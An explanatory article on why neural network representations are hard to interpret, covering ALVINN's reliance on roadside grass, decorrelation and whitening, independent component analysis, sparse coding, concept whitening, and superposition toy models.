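# Deep learning's black-box problem: why learned representations are hard to interpret, and where interpretability succeeds

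## What a neural network contains and what explaining it would mean

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning. A programmer specifies a large mathematical function, called an artificial neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until it performs a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph, choosing a move in a board game, or continuing a text. The black-box problem is that the people who build such a network usually cannot explain how it performs the task. They can print every number in it, but they mostly cannot tell what a given number stands for or why the network gave a particular output. Interpretability research tries to explain both.

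ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered an early self-driving vehicle, a modified Chevrolet van, using images from a road-facing camera. Dean Pomerleau built it as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It has most of the parts that matter in a neural network, and one of its failures is well documented.

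### Neurons, weights and training

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which a computer shrinks each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels. The resulting 960 numbers form the input layer. This layer is followed by a layer of five neurons and then an output layer of 30 neurons, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. The middle layer is called a "hidden" layer, which means only that it lies between input and output.

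A neuron, or unit, is a short calculation that ends in a single number, its activation. It multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function *g*:

activation = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

The *x*'s are the activations of the previous layer (or the pixels, for the first hidden layer) and the *w*'s are the weights. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to the sum. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) gives the example of a *g* that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. ALVINN used an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. *g* must be nonlinear, because otherwise a stack of layers would amount to one big weighted sum and could compute only what a single layer can.

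A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. Waibel's lecture *ALVINN* counts 3,994 weights in a version of the network with four hidden neurons: 961 for each hidden neuron (one for each of 960 pixels, plus a bias) and five for each of the 30 outputs.

Training set those 3,994 values; nobody chose them. Pomerleau drove the van for about five minutes while the computer recorded camera images and the direction he was steering at each one. Each image served as an input, with his steering direction as the right answer. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. A procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers it, and the cycle repeats. Because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road,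 the recordings contained no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore had the computer shift and rotate each image in 14 ways, as if the van had strayed, and correct the steering direction to match.

Every hidden neuron in ALVINN had its own weight for every pixel. Most of the vision networks that interpretability researchers have studied are instead convolutional. A convolutional layer has filters, which are small grids of weights, say three by three. The computer lays a filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each of the nine pixels by the weight over it, adds the products and applies *g*. It then slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation, until it has covered the whole image. Suppose the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The products add up to zero over an even patch of sky, but the sum is large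 where dark pixels on the left meet light pixels on the right. The resulting grid of activations marks where in the image such edges occur.

Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of activations called a channel, and a layer may have hundreds of channels. The next layer's filters slide over all of these channels at once, so neurons in later layers depend on larger regions of the image and more complicated patterns. Their weights are also harder to interpret. A person can look at a first-layer filter because its weights apply to pixels, but weights in the tenth layer apply to the activations of the ninth and mean little to anyone who does not already know what those activations mean.

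### Points, axes and directions

For a given input, the activations of one layer form a list of numbers. Researchers call this list the layer's representation of the input and treat it as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For example, the four-neuron version of ALVINN's hidden layer turns each road image into a point in a four-dimensional space. The same description applies to a large vision network, though each layer may have thousands of dimensions.

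In that space a single neuron is an axis, and a direction is any weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Moving a point along an axis changes one activation, while moving it along another direction changes several in fixed proportions. Every neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum, and so picks out a direction in the layer below. If the network represents some property of the input (a feature, such as "the road bends left"), the weighted sums can recover it equally well from a single neuron or from a combination of twenty. The function *g* acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes somewhat special but doesn't guarantee that each one carries a single feature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by about thirty researchers, report that the early practice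 of studying networks neuron by neuron proved difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

The word "representation" can also mislead. Engineers use it to mean a pattern of activations that affects later parts of the network. Philosophers of science tend to require also that parts of the model correspond to parts of the thing modelled, as the piers of a scale-model bridge correspond to real piers. Duede argues that the evidence does not support a general belief that the neurons and weights of trained networks correspond to individual aspects of the world in this way. A claim that a particular neuron does so needs its own evidence.

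### A box made of glass

An engineer can read any weight or activation in a neural network, change it, and run the network again. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) lists what a researcher knows about an artificial network: all of its connections, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule, and the complete history of what it received in training. Neuroscientists have nothing comparable for a brain. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the phrase "glass box" to "black box" because the numbers are visible but their meaning is unknown.

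People decide what a neural network's input and output numbers mean. For example, an input can be the brightness of a pixel, and an output can stand for a sharp left turn. The numbers in between, called hidden activations, have no assigned meaning. Training produces whatever activations lower the loss, and nothing in the procedure requires them to match a concept that people have a word for.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, which people understand far less well. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), the main thing then known about good weights was that optimisation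 can find them. The same review cites work in which researchers could guess as many as 95% of a network's weights from the remaining 5%. The full list of weights is therefore probably a very wasteful description of what the network does. A shorter description may exist, but redundancy alone does not reveal what it is or whether a person could follow it.

### The grass beside the road

ALVINN drove well on roads like the ones it had trained on. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Pomerleau recalled a 1991 drive when the vehicle suddenly swerved as it came to a bridge and he had to grab the wheel. The network had been using the grassy roadside as a guide, and the bridge had no grass.

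Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes a failure of this kind on a multi-lane highway. Each network trained on less than two miles of road. This stretch always had grass on the left, which appeared in the shrunken camera image as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The further left the van drifted, the larger the triangle grew and the more the van needed to steer right, so the triangle's size was a good guide to the correct steering. After training, the network had large weights on the pixels in the upper corners and made little use of the centre and bottom of the image. Pomerleau tested it on 32 images in which a guardrail stood where the grass had been. Its steering error was more than twice its average over the whole test set of 180 images, and he concluded that it would have driven off the road on the stretch with the guardrail.

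The large weights in the corners support this explanation, and the training images show why they would be there. Pomerleau's attempts to fix the problem provide stronger evidence. He first tried a standard remedy, adding random noise to every pixel during training, and the networks got worse. The noise obscured the thin lane markings but left the big triangle of grass intact, so the networks relied on the grass even more. He then added and removed whole patches, mostly towards the upper corners, so that the periphery was no longer a reliable guide. After that, the error on the guardrail images did not differ significantly from the error on the rest. However, the 32 images were ordinary photographs of the road. He did not take a single image and alter only the grass, so other differences between those scenes and the rest may have contributed to the error.

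A similar result occurred with another ALVINN network, which had learned to drive along a dirt road with a ditch on its right. When the van drove back the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other.

Pomerleau took this as support for a central claim of his thesis, that neural networks "are not just black boxes". He had a good case for ALVINN, but it had only four hidden neurons, and he could print each one's weights in the layout of the camera image and look at them. Even then, one neuron had large weights along the far right edge of the image that did not fit his interpretation of that neuron, and he conceded that such diagrams give only a rough explanation.

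### Three questions

People who ask how a network works may want to know any of three things: what a part of it responds to, what computation that part contributes to, or why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the first two, saying that a description of a component can cover what makes it activate or what happens after it does, and preferably both. They trace the third question to a separate line of research with its own methods.

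In ALVINN, knowing which roads activated one hidden neuron was not enough to explain what the neuron did. Pomerleau presented images with the road at many positions and angles and recorded the activations of the four hidden neurons. One became active for a wide range of roads, which revealed little about its role. It also suppressed the correct steering output for almost every road position and angle, so it seemed to hinder the network. Pomerleau then calculated its effect on a wrong output, 15 places along the row of 30, and found that the neuron was suppressing wrong directions and was crucial on roads that called for a shallow turn.

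A neuron in another of his networks shows how the first question differs from the third. Its activation was positive when the road lay to the left and negative when it lay to the right, so a natural label would be "road on the left". But the neuron also helped the network steer straight when the road ran straight ahead, which the label does not suggest. A neuron's contribution to an output is its activation times the weight connecting them. This neuron's weight to the output for steering straight was negative, and so was its activation on straight roads. With invented numbers, an activation of −0.5 and a weight of −0.8 would contribute +0.4 towards steering straight. The label was accurate but incomplete, so anyone who relied on it to explain the steering would have missed one of the causes.

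It is also least clear what would count as an answer to the third question. A table of activations multiplied by weights would accurately describe how the network produced the swerve at the bridge, but it would be of little use to a driver. "It was steering by the grass" is a much better answer, and finding it took knowledge of the weights, the image and the training road. Pomerleau's method for tracing contributions also needed a task where a few smoothly varying quantities, here the position and angle of the road, cover most of what matters. He expected such quantities to be harder to find for speech or handwriting.

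### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have brought different kinds of evidence to these questions. A mathematical proof holds for every network that meets its assumptions, but someone still has to check whether a real network meets them. One such assumption is that the neurons in a layer are decorrelated, meaning that their activations have zero linear correlation over the data. A toy model is a network so small, with training data so simple, that the researcher knows the right answer in advance. It can show that something is possible, such as superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, but not how common it is in large networks. Pictures of what excites a neuron bear on the first question and supply guesses about what the neuron responds to. To test whether these guesses help people, experimenters show them the pictures and count how often they then predict the neuron's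 response. Surveys examine many neurons to estimate what share have a meaning that someone can state. Without surveys, a few clear examples could be mistaken for the typical case.

Interventions come closest to answering the second and third questions. The researcher switches off or alters part of a network, and if the output changes as the explanation predicted, that part had a causal role, at least on the inputs tested. Case records are logs of what a program calculated on one occasion. The best known are those of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat champions at the board game Go. Such a log can show which numbers led to a move, but not why the network produced them. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. They propose checking whether an explanation makes good predictions about what the network will do, a test that applies to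 every kind of evidence.

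## The mathematics of decorrelated representations

Neurons in the same layer often carry overlapping information. If one responds to grass and another to the colour green, their activations rise and fall together over a set of photographs, and a person who knows the first can partly predict the second. Covariance is a measure of this shared variation. Write *h*ᵢ for the activation of neuron *i* and μᵢ for its average over *N* inputs. The covariance of neurons *i* and *j* is

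*C*ᵢⱼ = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*ᵢ − μᵢ)(*h*ⱼ − μⱼ)

where the sum runs over the inputs. It is positive if the two neurons tend to be above average on the same inputs, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they have no linear relationship. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer of *d* neurons these numbers fill a *d*-by-*d* table, the covariance matrix. The layer is decorrelated if every entry off the diagonal is zero. If every variance is also 1, the table is the identity matrix *I*, and engineers call the layer white.

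Decorrelation is equally compatible with readable and unreadable neurons, so the mathematics gives little support to the idea that it makes neural networks unreadable. People might suspect this because compressed computer files contain little repetition and are unreadable.

### Why remove redundancy

*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) traces the case for removing redundancy to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that reducing redundancy is important for how the brain organises sensory messages. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so listing the brightness of every point repeats information. A code without this repetition could convey the same scene more compactly.

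In artificial networks, redundancy also goes along with overfitting, the gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, trained image classifiers on different amounts of data, with and without dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. As overfitting shrank, so did the covariance between hidden neurons. To find out whether one caused the other, they added a penalty called DeCov to the loss:

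DeCov = ½ Σ *C*ᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

Cogswell and colleagues tested their DeCov penalty on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. In the training pictures, whenever the left digit was between 0 and 4, the right digit was between 5 and 9. In the test pictures the two digits were unrelated, so a network that had learned to use one as a clue to the other would make mistakes. Accuracy on the right digit was 96.75% for the plain network, 97.39% with dropout and 97.99% with DeCov. The misleading clue was stronger for the right digit, and DeCov's advantage over dropout was about twice as large there as on the left. They designed the task to suit their penalty and the gains are small, but the results suggest that removing covariance can remove a false association.

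### Decorrelation does not choose the axes

Let *h* be the list of activations in a white layer, shifted so that each neuron has mean zero. Its covariance matrix is then E[*hh*ᵀ], where E stands for the average over the data and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Let *Q* be any rotation of the space, with or without a reflection. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, which is equivalent to the equation *QQ*ᵀ = *I*. The covariance matrix of the rotated layer *Qh* is

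E[(*Qh*)(*Qh*)ᵀ] = *Q* E[*hh*ᵀ] *Q*ᵀ = *Q I Q*ᵀ = *QQ*ᵀ = *I*

The rotated layer is white too, but each neuron in *Qh* is a weighted combination of the neurons in *h*. If *h* has one feature per neuron, *Qh* will usually have several features per neuron. The two layers have the same covariance matrix, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

Many linear maps whiten the same inputs. A map that whitens *d* inputs has *d*² weights, but whiteness imposes only *d*(*d* + 1)/2 conditions on them, because the covariance matrix is symmetric. That leaves *d*(*d* − 1)/2 free parameters, which is one angle for two neurons and 130,816 parameters for 512. If a layer is decorrelated but its variances are unequal, most rotations would make its neurons correlated again. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation equalizes the variances, so that any rotation keeps the neurons decorrelated.

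A small example makes the problem concrete. Suppose that an image patch either contains an edge (*s*₁ = +1) or does not (*s*₁ = −1), and is either coloured (*s*₂ = +1) or grey (*s*₂ = −1). The two properties are independent, and each value is as common as its opposite. Two neurons mix them:

*u*₁ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2

| Patch | *s*₁ (edge) | *s*₂ (colour) | *u*₁ | *u*₂ |
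|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured, with an edge | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Grey, with an edge | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Coloured, no edge | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Grey, no edge | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Each mixed neuron has mean 0 and variance 1. Their product is zero in every row, so their covariance is zero, and the mixed layer is as white as the original one. Yet *u*₁ responds to both properties. It is high for coloured edges, low for plain grey patches, and 0 for both grey edges and patches of colour, so it does not distinguish those two. The mixing loses no information. The scaled sum (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 recovers *s*₁ exactly, so the layer still represents the edge, but along a diagonal direction instead of a single neuron's axis.

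The mixed neurons are also not independent. When *u*₁ is nonzero, *u*₂ is 0. If they were independent, both would be 0 on a quarter of the patches, but they are never both 0. Covariance doesn't detect this dependence because it measures only linear relationships, and when *u*₁ is 0, *u*₂ is positive as often as it is negative.

### Assumptions that recover the axes

On a graph, the four combinations of *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the corners of a square, and mixing tilts the square by 45 degrees. Someone who knew that the original properties were independent could rotate the square until the two coordinates were independent again, which is the idea behind independent component analysis (ICA). ICA fails if the data form a Gaussian cloud, the bell curve in several dimensions, because a white Gaussian cloud is round and looks the same after every rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability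 of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Linear Gaussian models often are not identifiable, and for linear models non-Gaussian sources provide the missing information. Even then, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) note in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* that the order and scale of the sources cannot be determined. A person also has to work out what each axis found by ICA represents.

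Sparse coding instead assumes that each input needs only a few features out of a large set. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) described each image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns. In training, they minimised the error in reconstructing the patch plus a penalty on the weights. One penalty they tried was the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum is lower when one pattern represents the patch than when two equally weighted patterns do, so the penalty favours some axes over others.

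The assumption has to fit the data, and in the edge-and-colour example it does not. The absolute values of *s*₁ and *s*₂ add up to 2 on every patch, while those of *u*₁ and *u*₂ add up to only 1.41, so sparse coding would produce the mixed neurons. The result reverses when the features are rare. If each source is 0 on nine patches out of ten and ±1 on the tenth, the sum averages 0.2 for the sources and about 0.27 for the mixtures.

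Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only covariance, so it misses the edges in photographs, which are rare enough for sparse coding to find. PCA picks the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Olshausen and Field applied it to 8-by-8-pixel patches of natural scenes and got 64 patterns, mostly waves of light and dark that covered the whole patch. They got identical-looking patterns from images with randomised phases. An image is a sum of such waves, and an edge appears where many of them line up. Randomising the phases shifts the waves out of line and destroys the edges, but it doesn't change the correlations between pixels, which are all that PCA uses.

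A second paper by the same pair, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), contains a direct test. They took a picture of squiggly lines, recorded the statistics of every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, and generated a new image with similar statistics, but the new image had no lines. When they instead recorded how often each complete 3-by-3 block occurred, the new image had short oriented lines like the original.

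Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to learn 192 patterns from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of the American northwest. Most were small edges, each at a particular place and angle. The method also recovered the right components from artificial images they had built from known sparse parts, which is better evidence that it works than the fact that the learned patterns look like edges.

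Bell and Sejnowski took 17,595 patches from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes, whitened them, and trained a further set of weights to make the outputs as independent as possible. Because the patches were already white, these weights had to be roughly a rotation. Most of the resulting filters were local and oriented, like edges. For comparison, they computed two other whitening solutions for the same images. PCA gave filters that looked like waves across the whole patch, and a symmetrical solution called ZCA gave spots centred on single pixels. All three solutions decorrelate the pixels, so their filters differ only because of what each method requires beyond decorrelation.

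### When the mixing is nonlinear

Both methods assume that an image is a weighted sum of its sources. That is reasonable for small patches, but a photograph is not a weighted sum of "dog", "distance" and "lighting". Once the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the sources. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

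Given any two continuous measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, we can replace *x*₂ by its percentile among cases with the same *x*₁. This percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 whatever the value of *x*₁, so it is independent of *x*₁. Independence alone therefore cannot distinguish an original source from any other measurement, such as the brightness of a single pixel.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). It concerns disentangled representations, in which a change in one underlying factor changes only one number. There are infinitely many ways to scramble any set of independent continuous factors so that every new factor depends on every old one but the overall distribution stays the same. A method that has only unlabelled data therefore cannot distinguish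 the scrambled factors from the originals.

Real data might still have enough structure to favour the right answer, so Locatello and colleagues tested six methods on seven image data sets. They trained more than 12,000 models, varying the strength of each method's penalty and running every setting from 50 random starting points. The choice of method seemed to matter less than the penalty strength and the random start, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Each network turned an image into ten averages with random noise around them. Researchers use the averages, but most of the methods penalised dependence between the noisy samples. Stronger penalties generally made the samples less correlated but the averages more correlated, except in a method that penalised the covariance of the averages directly.

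Extra information can make the problem solvable again. *Publications*, Hyvärinen's annotated list of his papers, describes a 2017 method that provably recovers nonlinearly mixed sources if they have suitable structure over time, as in a video or a sound recording. Other proofs use an additional observed variable, such as a class label, that changes how the sources are distributed. These results concern recovering the causes of the data. Recovering the features in a single layer may be easier. If those features combine by addition, the linear methods still apply to the layer's activations, however complicated the computation that produced them from the image.

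### Correlation in trained networks

Ordinary training leaves a good deal of correlation between channels. Many vision networks use batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's mean and variance but does not remove the covariance between channels. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) measured the correlations in the 16th layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer vision network, and found them still relatively strong after batch normalisation. Such networks are hard to interpret without being decorrelated, so decorrelation cannot be the general cause of the difficulty.

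Some newer training methods do penalise correlation, for reasons unrelated to interpretability. They train a network without labels by showing it two altered versions of each image, for example with different crops, and rewarding it for similar outputs. A network could achieve perfect similarity by giving the same output for every image, and the penalties rule this out. *Barlow Twins* (2021) takes its name from Horace Barlow. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) writes its loss as

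Σ (1 − *M*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ², with the second sum over *i* ≠ *j*

where *M*ᵢⱼ compares output *i* for the first version with output *j* for the second, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes each output agree with itself across the two versions, and the second decorrelates different outputs. *VICReg* (2021) has separate terms for the difference between the two versions, for any output whose standard deviation falls below 1, and for the covariance between outputs.

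Neither loss determines which axes the representation uses. If *M* is the identity matrix, it stays the identity when the outputs for both versions are rotated in the same way. A similar argument applies to VICReg once its outputs are white. A follow-up, *Radial-VCReg* (2026), adds "radial Gaussianization", which is meant to make the outputs' distances from the centre match those of a Gaussian cloud. This could make the axes harder to recover, because methods like ICA rely on non-Gaussian structure, and less of it remains as the outputs approach a round Gaussian cloud.

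### Why the neuron axes can still be special

So far nothing has distinguished a neuron from any other direction. If a network consisted only of weighted sums, you could rotate a layer, apply the opposite rotation to the next layer's weights, and leave every output unchanged. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives an example with three concepts. A linear network would behave identically whether it stored "noun" as (1, 0, 0), with "singular" and "animal" on the other two axes, or stored "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2) and the other two as similar mixtures.

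The function *g* breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. In the edge-and-colour example, suppose *g* turns negative numbers into zero. If each neuron carries one property, the four kinds of patch become (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are all different. The mixed neurons give (1.41, 0) for a coloured edge and (0, 1.41) for a grey one, but (0, 0) for both kinds of patch without an edge, so later layers cannot recover whether an edgeless patch was coloured. If the task depended on this information, the network would have a lower loss with one property per neuron.

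This pressure favours readable axes but does not guarantee them. A bias of 1.41 on each mixed neuron would keep both sums from going negative, and then *g* would destroy nothing. The mixed neurons are also better for some tasks. After *g*, the first one responds only to coloured edges, which is what a network needs if it is looking for them. Researchers have tested how strong the pressure is in real vision networks by comparing neurons with randomly rotated directions.

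### Concept whitening

Chen and colleagues made a layer readable by using the freedom to rotate it. Their module replaces one batch normalisation step in a vision network. It first whitens the layer, then applies a rotation *Q* learned from pictures of named concepts such as "airplane", "bed" and "person". Each concept gets an axis, and training chooses *Q* to maximise the average activation of each concept's pictures along its axis. The network trains on its main task, and after every 20 batches of images the procedure adjusts *Q*.

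The main task was to classify scenes into 365 categories. Chen and colleagues inserted the module into trained networks and trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy went from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet-18 and from 55.3% to 55.5% in DenseNet-161, and it stayed within one percentage point of the original in all four networks they tried. When they placed the module in the 16th layer of ResNet-18, the ten images with the highest activation on each of the three axes they displayed all showed the right concept, which is evidence against the idea that decorrelation makes networks unreadable.

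They also measured how similar the representations of different concepts were, relative to the similarity between pictures of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 with the module. An ordinary network with extra training to classify the concepts along its first few axes still had a ratio of 0.85, which is evidence that whitening, and not just the labels, helped separate the concepts. But the ratio depends on the angles between representations, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so it can't show whether the axes match their names.

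Chen and colleagues ran two other tests that do evaluate the axes. In the first, they checked how reliably activation along an axis ranked pictures of its concept above pictures of other concepts. The new axes generally did better than the best single filter of an ordinary network. In the second, they shuffled the values on one axis between images and measured how much the loss rose. Shuffling the "airplane" axis hurt the recognition of airfields but barely affected that of bedrooms, so the network was using the axis for a task where airplanes matter.

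An axis may still respond to something simpler than the concept it is named after. With the module in the second layer, the top images for "airplane" mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background, because two layers of processing are not enough to recognise an airplane. Someone must also choose the concepts and supply pictures of them. The similarity tests used seven concepts at a time. The remaining axes could rotate freely among themselves, so they had no more meaning than whitening alone would give them. Chen and colleagues concede that complete decorrelation may be too strict, since concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" tend to occur together. They suggest decorrelating only broad topics and letting the neurons within each topic stay correlated.

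## Storing more features than there are neurons

In the edge-and-colour example, the layer had two neurons for two properties, so a rotation could give each property its own neuron. A network that recognises a thousand kinds of object could use far more properties than a layer has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks store the extra features anyway by giving each one a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. If the hypothesis is right, there are too few axes for any rotation to give every feature its own, so some neurons have to respond to several features.

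The hypothesis depends on three conditions. First, many features must be able to lower the loss. Second, each input must contain only a few of them. Most positions in a photograph, for instance, contain no dog's head. Third, the network must tolerate or filter out some error, because when directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

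The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A space with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. But if small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*.

To see why, suppose a coin toss sets each of a direction's *d* coordinates to +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, so that the direction has length 1. The overlap of two such directions is a sum of *d* terms, each equally likely to be +1/*d* or −1/*d*. Most of these terms cancel, so the overlap is typically about 1/√*d* in size, or 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions.

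Large overlaps are very rare. In *d* dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε, positively or negatively, is at most 2e^(−*d*ε²/2). So there is a set of e^(*d*ε²/4) directions in which no two overlap by more than ε. With 1,024 dimensions and ε = 0.2, that is about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions squares the number, to about 780 million.

Some overlap is unavoidable. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use a known lower limit, the Welch–Rankin bound. Among *n* directions in *d* dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

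√((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 when they lie 120° apart. For 8,192 directions in 1,024 dimensions, the lower limit is only 0.029.

### The toy model

Even if the directions exist, training might not find them, and later layers might not be able to read the features back. Elhage and colleagues tested both in a very small network. Its input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A grid of weights *W* turns this list into *m* activations, with *m* smaller than *n*, and the same weights in reverse turn the activations back into *n* numbers:

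output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the choice of *g* that turns negative numbers into zero, and *b* is a list of biases. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. The model therefore computes the output for a feature by adding the feature's own value, a contribution from every other feature present in proportion to how much their directions overlap, and a bias, then setting the result to zero if it is negative.

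Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so the researchers generated synthetic data. They set each feature independently, to 0 with probability *S* and otherwise to a random number between 0 and 1. The loss was the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over features and inputs, where *x* is the input, *x*′ is the output and *I*ᵢ is the importance they assigned to feature *i*.

One of their networks had five features of unequal importance and two neurons. When the features were always present, training gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had neurons, however rare the features were.

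The loss explains the difference. Write *w*ᵢ for the direction of feature *i*. Without ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ·*w*ᵢ)², with the second sum over *i* ≠ *j*

The first term falls as more features get a direction of full length. The second rises with every overlap, so storing an extra feature is never worthwhile. With ReLU and a single feature present at value 1, the second term becomes Σ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*w*ⱼ·*w*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)². Negative overlaps now add nothing to this term, and a slightly negative bias cancels small positive ones. Overlap then raises the loss mainly when several features are present together, which seldom happens if they are rare.

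The simplest case has two features and one neuron, which can be positive for one feature and negative for the other. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses them. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare ways of recovering the features from the neuron. As the features become rarer, ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both, while a weighted sum leaves at least half unexplained.

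Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the two features were and how important the second one was. The best solution switched abruptly between ignoring one feature and storing both. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the trade-off as dividing a limited number of dimensions among the features, with each feature getting a share between 0 and 1. Many features get exactly 0 or 1, depending on how much they affect the loss.

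### A pentagon in a plane

The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Its five directions have length 1 and lie in a plane at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.309 and the other pairs by cos 144° = −0.809. Every bias is −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours, and a feature has the value 1 when it is present.

| Features present | Output at 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
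|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 72° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0° and 144° | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, it comes out as 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 and the other four come out as 0. The value is too low, but the network identifies the right feature, and larger weights and biases could raise the value to 1. Two neighbouring features that are active at once also come out correctly.

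The network fails, however, when the features at 0° and 144° are both present. Each receives 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network misses both. The feature at 72° is absent, but it receives 0.309 from each of the other two, and 0.309 remains after the bias, so the output wrongly shows it as present.

Half of the ten possible pairs fail in this way, so the arrangement is useful only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. If each is present on half of inputs, two or more occur together on about 81%.

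In the pentagon, superposition also makes individual neurons respond to several features. If the first neuron's axis points along 0°, its activations for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. It responds to all five, but its activation is the same for the second and fifth, so nobody could tell those two apart by looking at this neuron alone.

### How much a layer can hold

Larger layers can handle more active features at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed the same formula for features that are either on or off, and asked when the output is above zero for exactly those that are on. Suppose that *k* features are on and every overlap is about 1/√*d*. If the signs of the overlaps vary at random, the errors partly cancel and add up to about √(*k*/*d*), which stays small until *k* approaches *d*. If the signs are all the same, the errors add up to *k*/√*d*, which reaches 1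 when *k* = √*d*. For 1,024 neurons, that is 32 features.

Their theorems give similar limits for well-spread directions. For randomly chosen features, the formula almost always works when up to roughly *d*/log *n* of them are on, ignoring a constant factor. The guarantee for every possible combination holds only up to roughly √*d* features.

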